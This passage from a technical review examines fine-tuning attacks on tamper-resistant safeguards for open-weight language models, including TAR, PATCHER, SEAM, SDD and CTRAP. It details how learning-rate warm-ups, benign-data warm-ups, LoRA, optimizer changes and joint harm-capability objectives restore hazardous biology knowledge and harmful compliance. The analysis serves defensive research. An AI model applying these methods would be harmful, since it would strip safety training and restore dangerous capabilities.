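The initial safeguard, Random Mapping, gives every token a fixed random vector and trains the model to align its activations on forget-set text with those vectors in direction. This lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to chance. Fine-tuning attacks then raised it to 61.6% on average.

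The second stage, which trains against simulated attacks, has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the defender copies the current weights $\theta$ and runs a 64-step fine-tuning attack on the copy, which ends at $\theta'=\theta+\Delta$. In the outer loop, the defender measures how safe the attacked copy is and changes the original weights accordingly:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\lambda_{\text{TR}}\nabla_{\theta'}\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta')+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\right).$$

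The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is lowest when the attacked model is as uncertain as possible about forget-set text, giving equal probability to all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. The retain loss penalizes errors on ordinary text and changes in the model's activations on that text.

Computing the exact gradient would require differentiating $\Delta$ with respect to $\theta$ through all 64 steps of the attack. This is impractical for a model with billions of parameters, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat $\Delta$ as a constant. They compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it directly to the original weights. They trained the biosecurity model with 750 of these outer updates.

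The six simulated attackers for biosecurity covered a fairly narrow range, combining three choices of data with two learning rates. Two of the data choices were forget-type text from different sources, and the third was retain-set text followed by forget-set text. All six updated every weight in the model, used the standard optimizer AdamW, and started at the full learning rate.

### What the developers claimed and conceded

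An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on tests with 28 attackers. In the revised version, Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biosecurity model against 26 attacks of 500 steps each. Its WMDP-Bio score rose from 28.1% to an average of 35.2%, compared with 61% to 66% for four other removal methods. In one longer test, the attacker's prediction error stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps, while the same attack defeated one of the other methods in under 20 steps. When the researchers varied the length of the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps, longer ones gave longer protection.

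The TAR paper acknowledges several weaknesses. The most important for an attacker is its uneven resistance to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, so that the model computes with $W+BA$. TAR also held up unevenly against some unfamiliar learning rates. Qi and colleagues confirmed that switching one of the original attacks to LoRA, with everything else unchanged, largely broke the defense. The obvious explanation is that none of the simulated attacks used LoRA.

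TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at suppressing dangerous knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, an average of 63.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeded on a version trained to keep refusing harmful requests, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary chat model.

The defended model was worse at ordinary tasks too. Before any attack, its score on the parts of MMLU unrelated to the restricted subject fell from 67.3% to 54.7%, and Qi and colleagues found that its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. When asked "What is microbiology?", the model replied with gibberish. Its low score on WMDP-Bio may therefore partly reflect general damage to the model, and some of what an attacker recovers through fine-tuning may be general ability.

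Tamirisa and colleagues also report that wherever TAR prevented attackers from recovering the restricted knowledge, the attacked model did badly on ordinary questions too. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model capable is the attacker's problem. Their argument has some merit under the joint success condition, and the result makes TAR look partly like a self-destruction defense. However, honest users could ruin their own copy of the model if their training data happened to include restricted material.

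### A loss spike in the first steps

Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on the released biosecurity model, five times each with different random seeds. Each attack trained on forget-set text for 1,000 steps. Before the attacks, the model scored near chance on WMDP-Bio, and the undefended control scored about 71%.

| Attack | Score in the original tests | Best score in five reruns |
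|---|---|---|
| Smaller batches, constant learning rate | Near chance | Above 60% |
| Larger batches, constant learning rate | About 45% | Above 60% |
| Larger batches, 30-step warm-up | Near chance | Above 60% |

These are the best results of five, and the original scores also fell within the range of the reruns. TAR had therefore made the attacks unreliable, which gives some protection, but an attacker can repeat a failed run. In the MIT thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) tested both full-parameter and parameter-efficient fine-tuning and also found that the same attack succeeded from some initializations and failed from others.

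Tamirisa and colleagues found that the original tests had missed this because a software library was overriding their random seeds, so the test attacks presented the data in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. With the fault corrected, TAR still gave consistent protection for 500 steps, but at 1,000 steps the outcome varied with the order of the data.

Qi and colleagues then looked at why some runs failed. In the two attacks that had originally scored near chance, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the loss rose sharply. They suspected that these gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights, which broke the model before it could learn anything from the attack.

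A simple model shows why the size of the early steps would matter so much. Suppose that along some direction the attacker's loss is a quadratic with curvature $\kappa$, and the weights are a distance $x$ from its minimum. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes that distance to

$$x_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta\kappa)\,x .$$

If $\eta\kappa$ is below 2, the distance to the minimum shrinks. If it is 10, the step overshoots and lands nine times as far away on the other side, where the gradient is nine times as large, so the next step overshoots by even more. An attacker who starts with a small enough $\eta$ can descend without diverging and raise the learning rate after reaching flatter ground. AdamW rescales its steps, so its exact threshold differs, but it can overshoot in the same way.

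The model also helps locate the problem. A gentler schedule can change the weights reached in the first few steps, but not the first gradient, which depends only on the released weights and the first batch of data.

A learning-rate warm-up starts training with a tiny learning rate and raises it gradually. One of the original attacks had a 30-step warm-up, but its loss still spiked. Qi and colleagues extended the warm-up to 100 steps and let the learning rate decline smoothly afterwards. The spike largely disappeared, the loss fell steadily toward zero, and the attack consistently restored most of the WMDP-Bio score. The new attack used the same number of steps and amount of computation as the original.

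They changed both the length of the warm-up and the later decline, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The warm-up is the more likely cause, since the loss curves show the instability in the opening steps.

Tamirisa and colleagues had rejected an earlier objective because it raised the attacker's loss only at the start of the simulated run, but part of the final model's resistance apparently still came from attacks starting badly. None of the simulated attacks had a warm-up, so the training did not discourage a solution that works only against attackers who start without one.

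### Warming up on benign data

An attacker can also start with a benign-data warm-up, fine-tuning the defended model on harmless text before switching to harmful text.

The benign stage should help because TAR's retain loss keeps the model's behavior on ordinary text stable, so the gradients of that text should be fairly small and well behaved at the released weights. The attacker can safely follow them out of the region where harmful training is unstable. Harmful training then starts from weights that the defender may never have attacked in simulation. But the benign stage might not help if the unstable region is wide or if ordinary training moves the weights along the region instead of out of it.

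A learning-rate warm-up makes the early steps smaller but keeps their harmful direction, while a benign-data warm-up changes their direction but doesn't necessarily make them smaller. An attacker can use both, and may have to, because suddenly switching to harmful data at the full learning rate could bring the spike back.

Tamirisa and colleagues discovered the benign-first attack when it broke earlier versions of TAR. When the simulated set did not include it, 500-step versions of the attack raised the WMDP-Bio score to 58.7%. They then added a simulated version that switches from retain-set to forget-set text at a random point, on average about two-thirds of the way through the 64 steps. The score after the same attacks dropped to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

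This is the best evidence that simulation can repair a known weakness, and the repair also held against attacks nearly eight times as long as the simulated ones. However, the paper is unclear about which attack the defense withstood. It describes the test as retain-set training followed by forget-set training, but its appendix gives the reverse order, with forget-set text for the first 40% of the steps and retain-set text for the rest. An attack in that order doesn't test whether a benign start gets the model past the unstable region.

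Qi and colleagues also left out the harmful stage and trained the TAR model only on the retain set, with the 100-step learning-rate warm-up. The model recovered most of its WMDP-Bio score. As with RepNoise, this suggests that the defense had hidden the knowledge without removing it. It also means that an attacker can recover most of that knowledge through benign training alone.

However, the retain set consisted of biology passages that a language model had judged not to be about cellular biology, and some of them could have taught the model knowledge relevant to the test or helped it recall such knowledge. The run also took nearly three times as much computation as the attack on forget-set text. Because it combined benign data with a gentle learning rate, its result doesn't show how much each contributed.

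Tamirisa and colleagues found a smaller effect with less related data. Two passes over economics text raised the WMDP-Bio score only from 28.1% to 30.1%, but the learning rate was a tenth of that in the retain-set run. The other parts of WMDP provide better evidence against new learning. With some settings and seeds, training on the biology text also restored the model's scores in chemical security and cybersecurity, and biology passages can hardly have taught it cybersecurity.

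### Longer and broader simulated attacks

Defenders can respond by simulating stronger attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) does this with a defense called PATCHER, which simulates attacks of 300 steps instead of TAR's 64. Running such an attack before every update would take too much compute, so PATCHER runs one and reuses it across updates.

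It works in rounds. First, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, the attack vector $\delta$. Then the defender trains the original model for 1,000 steps on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta)=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_s(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_s(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the prediction error on safe answers and $\alpha$ is one half. The model learns to answer safely both as it stands and with the attack vector added to its weights. After 15 rounds, the defender releases it. PATCHER doesn't explicitly reward a high loss for the attacker, so it has less reason than TAR to produce weights that merely make training blow up.

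The paper supports the longer simulations with a bound on $\sigma$, the relative error in the gradient that the defender trains on. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the bound is approximately

$$\sigma\lesssim\eta\,c_h\,n+\eta\,c_s\,r\,(n-m).$$

Here $m$ is the number of steps in the simulated attack and $n$ the number in the real one, which is at least as long. The constants $c_h$ and $c_s$ limit the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and $r$ limits how large the harmful gradient can be relative to the safe one. Simulating longer attacks shrinks the second term. The first term remains even when the lengths match, and it grows with the length of the real attack. The bound also assumes that the real attacker uses plain gradient descent with the same data and learning rate as the simulated one. These are strong assumptions, because an attacker can choose all three after reading the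 paper.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. In the main tests, the attacker fine-tuned the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps. The default training set mixed 200 harmful examples with 800 math problems. The control model had learned the same refusals through ordinary training. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the attacked models fulfilled on HEx-PHI and on AdvBench, another standard collection.

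| Source of harmful data | AdvBench, control | AdvBench, PATCHER | HEx-PHI, control | HEx-PHI, PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0 | 18.2 | 58.6 | 26.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 | 37.1 | 66.6 | 47.8 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 | 71.4 | 71.1 | 57.3 |

PATCHER was trained against BeaverTails attacks. It did well against new examples from that dataset but worse against attacks from the other two datasets. On AdvBench, the Toxic-DPO attack nearly eliminated its advantage.

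The measured benefit also depends heavily on which model judges the replies. With the main judge, Qwen3-Max, PATCHER cut the average success rate of the BeaverTails attack across three benchmarks from 51.1% to 20.9%, a 59% reduction. With four other language models as judges, the reduction was only 22% to 27%. The headline figure of a 67.5% reduction on AdvBench therefore probably overstates the benefit.

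Simulated attacks of 50 steps gave little protection, 300 steps gave much more, and further increases brought smaller gains. Reusing an attack vector for longer also weakened the protection, since attack success on AdvBench rose from 8.8% when the defender replaced the vector every 200 steps to 18.2% when it was replaced every 1,000.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* also reports adaptive attacks on PATCHER. Changing the learning-rate schedule had only a mild effect, so the weakness that defeated TAR doesn't seem to be a major one for PATCHER. Training on benign data before harmful data worked better for the attacker than the reverse order, though PATCHER beat the other defenses in both cases.

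Other changes to the attack weakened the defense more. Switching the optimizer from AdamW to RMSProp raised the overall attack success rate to 44.9%. A loss that both rewarded harmful answers and penalized refusals raised it above 40%. LoRA at five times the default learning rate raised it above 60%, which was still lower than for any other defense compared. The paper suggests adding more learning rates, optimizers and losses to the simulated attacks.

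AntiDote (2025) also broadens the simulation, by training a hypernetwork to produce harmful LoRA weights for the model. The defender alternates between improving the hypernetwork and training the model to withstand the weights it produces. The simulated attacker can therefore respond to the defense as it develops, and it covers the low-rank updates that TAR's training left out. But low-rank updates are a restricted kind, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* counts AntiDote among the defenses designed mainly for restricted updates. That paper's full-parameter tests did not include AntiDote, so they don't show how AntiDote compares with PATCHER.

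### Whether simulation can cover an attacker who moves second

A defender who trains against simulated attacks controls an average over a set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ chosen in advance:

$$\theta_{\text{def}}\approx\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\right].$$

The attacker sees $\theta_{\text{def}}$ and then picks the best attack the attack budget allows. Even a defense that withstands every simulated attack is not guaranteed to withstand an attack outside the simulated set.

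Lengthening an attack also takes far more computation for the defender than for the attacker. With one simulated 64-step attack per update, TAR's 750 updates require 48,000 attack steps. Doubling the length of every simulated attack would add another 48,000, while an attacker who doubles a 1,000-step run adds only 1,000. PATCHER reduces this imbalance considerably, since its 15 simulated attacks of 300 steps total only 4,500.

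Simulating a wide variety of attacks is harder because of the compute it requires. Three optimizers, four learning rates, three losses, three data schedules and a choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning already make 216 combinations, even without varying the harmful data.

The defender may not have to simulate every attack, because protection can generalize. TAR trained against simulated attacks of 64 steps and gave consistent protection against attacks of 500 steps, and PATCHER kept its lead over the other defenses as test attacks grew longer. In both cases, though, protection extended better to longer versions of the simulated attacks than to different kinds of attack. LoRA fine-tuning got around TAR, and changing the optimizer or the harmful dataset weakened PATCHER.

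Tamirisa and colleagues expect that future work could easily fix the gaps they found, and they may well be right about any single gap. For example, a defender could add LoRA and a long warm-up to TAR's simulated attacks. But the attacker would then read the new list and look for an attack that isn't on it. A learned attacker like AntiDote's makes that search harder, but it too stops adapting when the defender releases the weights.

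## Optimizing for harm and capability together

Most of the attacks described so far lower the harmful loss without protecting the model's general capability. This is reasonable against an anchoring defense, where the main difficulty is making the model harmful at all. It should work less well against the three self-destruction defenses, SEAM, SDD and CTRAP, which allow harmful training but try to make that training ruin the model. An attacker who knows this can train for harm and capability at the same time.

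### How the three defenses tie harm to damage

SEAM sets the gradients of harmful and ordinary data against each other by penalizing their cosine. Training on the cosine between two gradients would normally require second derivatives, which are far too expensive for a large model. Wang and colleagues estimate their effect by moving the weights a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in some direction $d$ and measuring how a gradient $g$ changes:

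$$\Delta_d\,g=\frac{g(\theta+\epsilon d)-g(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

The gradient of the cosine is then approximately

$$\frac{\Delta_p\,g_a}{\|g_a\|}+\frac{\Delta_q\,g_b}{\|g_b\|}.$$

Here $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the harmful and ordinary gradients. The vector $p$ is the ordinary gradient, scaled to length one, minus its component along the harmful gradient; $q$ is the same with the two gradients swapped. A distance of $10^{-3}$ worked well. At $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-2}$, either the model was worse before any attack or the self-destruction was weaker.

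The table shows the results of fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps, averaged over 20 random seeds. Harmfulness runs from 0 to 100. Capability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing gives about 25.

| Learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: capability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
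| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The undefended control kept its capability throughout, so the defense caused the collapse in the last two rows. The collapse also depends on the cosine term. When Wang and colleagues cut that term's weight to a hundredth of its default, the attack at $10^{-4}$ produced a model with a harmfulness of 67.5 and a capability of 47.3.

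*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) pairs about 8,000 harmful requests with fluent answers to unrelated questions. For example, a request for help with cyberbullying a child gets a short biography of J.K. Rowling. A filter rejects any answer that is relevant to the request, and the defender then fine-tunes the model on the pairs in the ordinary way. The reasoning is that an attacker has to make the harmful answer more likely than the model's original one. If the original answer is well written, making it less likely should damage the model's writing in general.

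The last step of this reasoning is weak. Harmful training lowers the probability of the Rowling biography as a reply to a question about cyberbullying, but not necessarily the probability of a biography when someone asks for one. Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem that treats the language model as a classifier relying on some useful and some misleading features. It states that malicious fine-tuning lowers general accuracy for certain numbers of these features, but it doesn't show that SDD produces those numbers. The published proof also ends by requiring an inequality that cannot hold, because the side that should be smaller contains every term of the other side plus additional nonnegative terms. The theorem may still be true, since suitable numbers do exist.

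In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat defended with SDD gave no replies with the top harm score after fine-tuning on up to 100 harmful examples, while up to 80% of the undefended model's replies received that score. Malicious fine-tuning also cut the defended model's MMLU score from 47.0% to 29.3%, but the capability table doesn't include an undefended model after the same attack, so it doesn't show how much of the drop SDD caused. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker can use any data and any loss function, but the attacks they report train only on harmful examples.

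CTRAP builds its trap around one simulated harmful step. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, minimize

$$\ell(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{align}})+\mu\,\ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla\ell(\theta;\mathcal{D}_h);\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{general}}\big),$$

where $\ell_{\text{collapse}}$ is lowest when the model predicts the word "error" at every position of an ordinary dialogue, $\alpha$ is the size of the simulated step and $\mu$ is the weight on the trap. They designed CTRAP for fine-tuning services, where the attacker supplies only data. After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, a moderation model judged 11.3% of the defended Gemma-2-9B's answers harmful, against 65.5% for a model with ordinary safety training. The main results don't include capability after the attack, though a sample reply from the attacked model consists almost entirely of the word "error".

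How well the trap works depends on $\alpha$, the size of the step it simulates. In a test with 100 harmful examples, 2.2% of answers were harmful with the default $\alpha$ of 0.1, 8.4% with 0.05 and 10.8% with 0.5. Yi and colleagues suggest that the wrong step size fails to imitate the real attack properly. If so, an attacker in the open-weight setting has some room to exploit this, because they choose the real step size after the release.

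### The joint objective

All three defenses count on an attacker who pays no attention to capability during training. The obvious response is to add capability loss to the objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(\theta),\qquad\lambda>0.$$

In practice this means training on harmful examples and ordinary instructions together.

A model with two parameters shows why this could work. Both start at zero, $(u,v)=(0,0)$, and the harmful loss is $(1-u)^2$ and the capability loss is $(u-v)^2$. The model becomes harmful as $u$ approaches 1, and it remains capable as long as $v$ stays close to $u$.

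Harmful loss doesn't depend on $v$, so an attacker who minimizes it alone moves to $(1,0)$. Harmful loss is then 0 and capability loss has risen from 0 to 1, which is the outcome a self-destruction defense is designed to produce. An attacker who minimizes the joint objective takes the same first step, because capability loss is flat at the starting point. Once $u$ exceeds $v$, minimizing the capability term also increases $v$. For any positive $\lambda$, the descent ends at $(1,1)$, where both losses are 0.

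The joint attack is slower, however. With $\lambda=1$, the slowest part of the error decays at a rate of $3-\sqrt5\approx0.76$, compared with 2 for the harm-only attack, so the attacker needs about 2.6 times as long. With $\lambda=0.2$, it takes about six times as long. Capability also gets worse before it recovers, and a tester who stopped early could mistake the temporary drop for lasting damage.

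Now suppose that capability loss is $u^2$ instead. Becoming harmful and losing capability are then the same movement, and $v$ offers no way out. The best compromise with equal weights is $u=1/2$, where both losses are 1/4. Other weights only trade one loss for the other, since $\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_h}+\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_c}=1$ everywhere between $u=0$ and $u=1$. The joint success condition can therefore hold only if

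$$\sqrt{\tau_h}+\sqrt{\tau_c}\ge1 .$$

An attacker who needs both losses below 1/4 fails with any optimizer and any budget. If a defense makes a model lose capability in this way whenever it becomes harmful, optimizing the joint objective doesn't help the attacker.

Real defenses probably can't achieve this in the strict sense. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has the same architecture as the SEAM version, reached a harmfulness of 77.5 with its capability intact. So weights that are both harmful and capable exist, and changing the released weights doesn't remove them. A defense can only make them hard to reach from where the attacker starts. That may be enough if reaching them takes more resources than the attacker has.

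For SEAM, it is possible to work out which values of $\lambda$ could help at the first step. Let $k$ be the strength of the opposition, meaning the cosine with its minus sign removed, and let $r=\|g_a\|/\|g_b\|$ be the size of the harmful gradient relative to the ordinary one. A small step of plain gradient descent on the joint objective lowers both losses if

$$kr<\lambda<\frac{r}{k}.$$

With $k=1/2$ and $r=1$, any $\lambda$ between 1/2 and 2 works. With a smaller $\lambda$ the step still damages capability, and with a larger one it raises the harmful loss. The range disappears only when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions ($k=1$). SEAM also raises the harmful loss before release, which could make the harmful gradient large and push the useful values of $\lambda$ well above 1. This calculation covers a single small step, and both gradients change during training, but it shows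 that a test with only small values of $\lambda$ could miss the attack.

### SideStepper

In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues tested the joint objective with an attack called SideStepper. It gives equal weight to 10,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 10,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca, and makes three passes over the mixture. They used the same settings against six defenses. They built five of these (Booster, CTRAP, VAA, Vaccine and SDD) themselves on three base models: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the sixth, SAM-unlearning, they attacked a single checkpoint released by its developers.

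Harmfulness here is the share of 18,189 held-out BeaverTails questions for which a classifier judged the model's reply harmful. SideStepper raised this share by 0.200 to 0.738. On the three SDD models, the increases were 0.705, 0.691 and 0.693, with little change in capability.

Capability here means the change in average accuracy on four benchmarks since just before the attack, so it excludes any damage the defense had already done. This matters for SAM-unlearning, whose released checkpoint was probably badly impaired on these benchmarks. In a separate test, at most 100 steps of harmful training raised the checkpoint's average accuracy by 0.253, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, by 0.468. Harmful examples are very unlikely to have taught it common sense, and almost any further training might have raised its scores.

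SideStepper clearly produced harmful models. Determining whether the capability term was responsible would require a harm-only attack with the same budget. The appendices instead report attacks that use each defense's published attack settings on the common data. The table shows the results for the five defenses that Zloczower and colleagues built, with the models in the order Llama-2, Qwen3, Llama-3.1.

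| Defense | Harmful data in the published-settings attack | Rise in harmful replies | Change in average capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDD | 100 examples, all harmful | 0.570, 0.689, 0.785 | −0.003, +0.003, −0.019 |
| VAA | 10% of the mixture | 0.565, 0.439, 0.684 | −0.026, +0.050, −0.090 |
| Vaccine | 10% of the mixture | −0.002, +0.025, +0.636 | +0.007, +0.020, −0.012 |
| Booster | 10% of the mixture | 0.157, 0.102, 0.340 | −0.008, +0.005, +0.002 |
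| CTRAP | 10% of 500 examples | 0.029, 0.020, 0.075 | +0.024, +0.007, +0.016 |

Five passes over 100 harmful examples, about 50 steps, had already defeated SDD, making the model harmful without reducing its capability. On Llama-3.1, this small attack made the model more harmful than SideStepper did, although SideStepper used 60 times as many harmful examples, counting repeats. These SDD models did not self-destruct, so the joint objective was unnecessary against them.

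That contradicts the results of Chen and colleagues, and there are two plausible explanations. SDD may fail when the attack data change, since Chen and colleagues used harmful examples from AdvBench and Zloczower and colleagues used BeaverTails. It's also possible that the defense wasn't installed properly in the reproduction. Repeating the published attack is supposed to rule out a faulty reproduction, but it can do so only if the defense withstands the attack, and SDD didn't.

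CTRAP is the more promising case for SideStepper. It held up well against its published attack, which raised harmfulness by at most 0.075, while SideStepper raised it by at least 0.200 on every model. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the capability term, because nine-tenths of the data in the published attack was already harmless. SideStepper used a smaller share of ordinary data, and it used 10,000 distinct harmful examples where the published attack used 50. The extra harmful data could explain the whole difference.

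The appendices contain one direct comparison of the harm-only and joint objectives, for Vaccine on Qwen3-8B. Vaccine is an anchoring defense with no trap to disarm, so this comparison provides little evidence about SDD or CTRAP.

A proper control would run the same attack on CTRAP without the ordinary examples. Removing them halves both the data and the number of steps, so "equal budget" could mean either the same number of passes over the harmful examples or the same number of steps, which would require twice as many passes. It would be best to run both versions and measure capability throughout, since the joint objective is supposed to help by preserving capability and might not increase harmfulness.

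The later version of the paper, retitled *A Few Steps Further*, drops SideStepper without giving a reason. The researchers say they used only harmful data in the new experiments so that nobody could attribute the results to a stronger or defense-specific attack. In those experiments, long harm-only training made every defended model more harmful, including the SDD and CTRAP models. This strengthens the suspicion that much of SideStepper's effect came from the amount of harmful training, although the two versions score harmfulness differently and their figures aren't comparable.

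### Kick-Settle

The first version also described an attack, Kick-Settle, that keeps the harm-only objective but changes the learning rate. It spends the first part of the run at 50 to 100 times the usual rate, then drops to the usual rate and decays smoothly to a hundredth of it. The large early steps are meant to move the weights out of the region that the defense controls, so that ordinary harmful training starts from a point the defender never prepared.

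This is the opposite of what worked against TAR, where the attacker had to start gently because large early steps wrecked the model. The two attacks differ because they target different obstacles. A kick makes sense when the defense has flattened the harmful loss around the released weights and small steps make little progress, but much less sense when the loss is steep and training is likely to diverge.

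Zloczower and colleagues tried Kick-Settle on SDD, which is an odd choice because SDD doesn't protect a region of any particular size around the released weights. It changes how the model answers harmful questions, in the hope that undoing the change will be destructive. About 50 ordinary steps had already defeated SDD in the same study, so success with Kick-Settle can't show that the kick was needed. The later version drops this attack too, again without giving a reason.

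A kick could easily backfire against SEAM. In Wang and colleagues' tests, capability collapsed once the learning rate reached $10^{-4}$, and a kick at 50 times a typical rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ would be ten times higher than that. A very short kick might do less damage than the 250 steps they ran, but the settling phase probably couldn't repair a collapsed model. Wang and colleagues trained a collapsed model with a capability of 24.5 for 50 passes over 10,000 examples. Whether they used ordinary data, harmful data or a mixture, its capability rose to 25.8 at most, compared with 51.6 for the original model.

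They conclude that a failed attack is very hard to undo. That is true of the ruined copy, but an attacker who has the released weights can reload them and try something else, losing only the compute used on the failed run. The practical lesson is to protect capability during the attack rather than try to restore it later.

### SEAM's own adaptive tests

Zloczower and colleagues include SEAM in their classification of defenses but don't report SideStepper results for it. The evidence on joint attacks against SEAM comes from Wang and colleagues, who report that it withstood several attempts to bypass it. Because the two groups tested different defenses, their results don't directly conflict.

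Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 and its capability exceeds 30. The capability threshold is only a little above guessing. The harmfulness threshold is also low, which makes the test hard for the defender to pass.

Their test most similar to SideStepper adds an ordinary-task loss to the attacker's objective, with a weight $\lambda$ of up to 0.20. It is otherwise the same as the attack in the first table that uses a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$.

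| $\lambda$ | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: capability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.01 | 78.5 | 51.8 | 5.5 | 42.9 |
| 0.05 | 75.5 | 52.2 | 5.5 | 43.8 |
| 0.10 | 69.7 | 52.9 | 9.1 | 43.3 |
| 0.20 | 65.7 | 52.9 | 9.4 | 44.6 |

SEAM passed every time by the paper's standard, and at $\lambda=0.20$ it was still far less harmful than the undefended model. However, adding the ordinary-task loss tripled SEAM's harmfulness and slightly improved its capability, as the argument for the joint objective predicts, while it made the attack on the undefended model less effective. The tests stopped at $\lambda=0.20$, a fifth of the weight that SideStepper used, with harmfulness just below the threshold. Capability was still about six points lower than before the attack, which suggests that $\lambda$ was too small to cancel the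 damage.

Mixing harmful examples into ordinary data gave similar results. With one-fifth harmful data, SEAM's harmfulness was 9.5 and its capability 50.8, the same as before the attack. The undefended model's harmfulness reached 76.6. SEAM still suppressed harmful behavior, but the model did not self-destruct. Purely harmful data at the same learning rate had produced a less harmful and less capable model. The mixture seems to have disabled the self-destruct mechanism, so that the protection came from SEAM's other terms, which train refusals and raise the initial harmful loss.

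The trend is somewhat uncertain because three consecutive harmfulness scores for SEAM (5.5, 5.5 and 9.1) are the same in both experiments. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. The attacks also ran for only 250 steps, with batches of four. If the mixed dataset had the default 1,000 examples, only about 200 were harmful.

Yi and colleagues ran a comparable test on CTRAP, with harmful examples making up to a quarter of the data. On Gemma-2-9B, the share of harmful answers never exceeded 3.3%, but it reached only 28.4% without the defense, so the attack was weak. The ordinary data came from a sentiment task whose answers are the single words "positive" and "negative", so it barely trains the model on ordinary conversation, where CTRAP's collapse is meant to occur. Conversational data would be a harder test because it directly penalizes a model that answers everything with "error". Yi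 and colleagues show that harmful learning and collapse both slow on mixed data, but their plot is hard to interpret. They describe the collapse loss as rising when the trap activates, while by their own definition it should fall.

Wang and colleagues also attacked SEAM's protective term. Their reversal attack minimizes harmful loss while raising the cosine between the two gradients again, with a weight of the same size as the one used to build the defense. In principle this is the most targeted attack on SEAM, and an attacker who knows any other defense's loss could train against its protective term in the same way. The attack failed on SEAM. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, harmfulness reached 8.2 and capability fell to 35.5. At $8\times10^{-5}$ the model collapsed completely, which it had not done under the plain attack at that rate.

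Wang and colleagues think that once training has settled into the trap, the uneven shape of the loss makes it difficult to get back out. Another possible explanation is that the attack tries to undo the opposition between the gradients while it is already following the harmful one, so the damage may happen before the gradients are realigned. An attacker could realign the gradients before using any harmful objective, or give the reversal more weight. The published test used one weight and a single stage, so it doesn't rule out either option.

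One of two less informative tests added random noise to the gradients. This made almost no difference at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, where harmfulness stayed below 2 and capability near 25. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that SEAM doesn't depend on precise gradient directions. But if the noise averages zero, the average step still follows the harmful gradient, which is the direction in which SEAM is designed to degrade the model's capability.

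Freezing layers 10 to 20 of the model had more effect. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, capability after the attack was 37.3 instead of 25.8, while harmfulness rose only to 6.4. Freezing those layers evidently avoided much of the self-destruction. It may also have made harmful learning harder in general, but there seems to have been no undefended control with the same layers frozen to test this, since the table's figures for the undefended model are identical to those from the attack without frozen layers.

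Models defended with SEAM crossed the paper's threshold in a few other tests. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the plain attack at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ gave a harmfulness of 12.6 and a capability of 35.5. On the 3-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ gave a harmfulness of 17.5 and a capability of 40.4. When the attack used categories of harm that SEAM had not trained on, the lowest learning rate gave 11.7 and 49.7. These breaches are small compared with the undefended models' harmfulness scores of 78.0, 77.4 and 27.1 under the same attacks, but they show that results of 9.4 or 9.5 on one model leave little margin.

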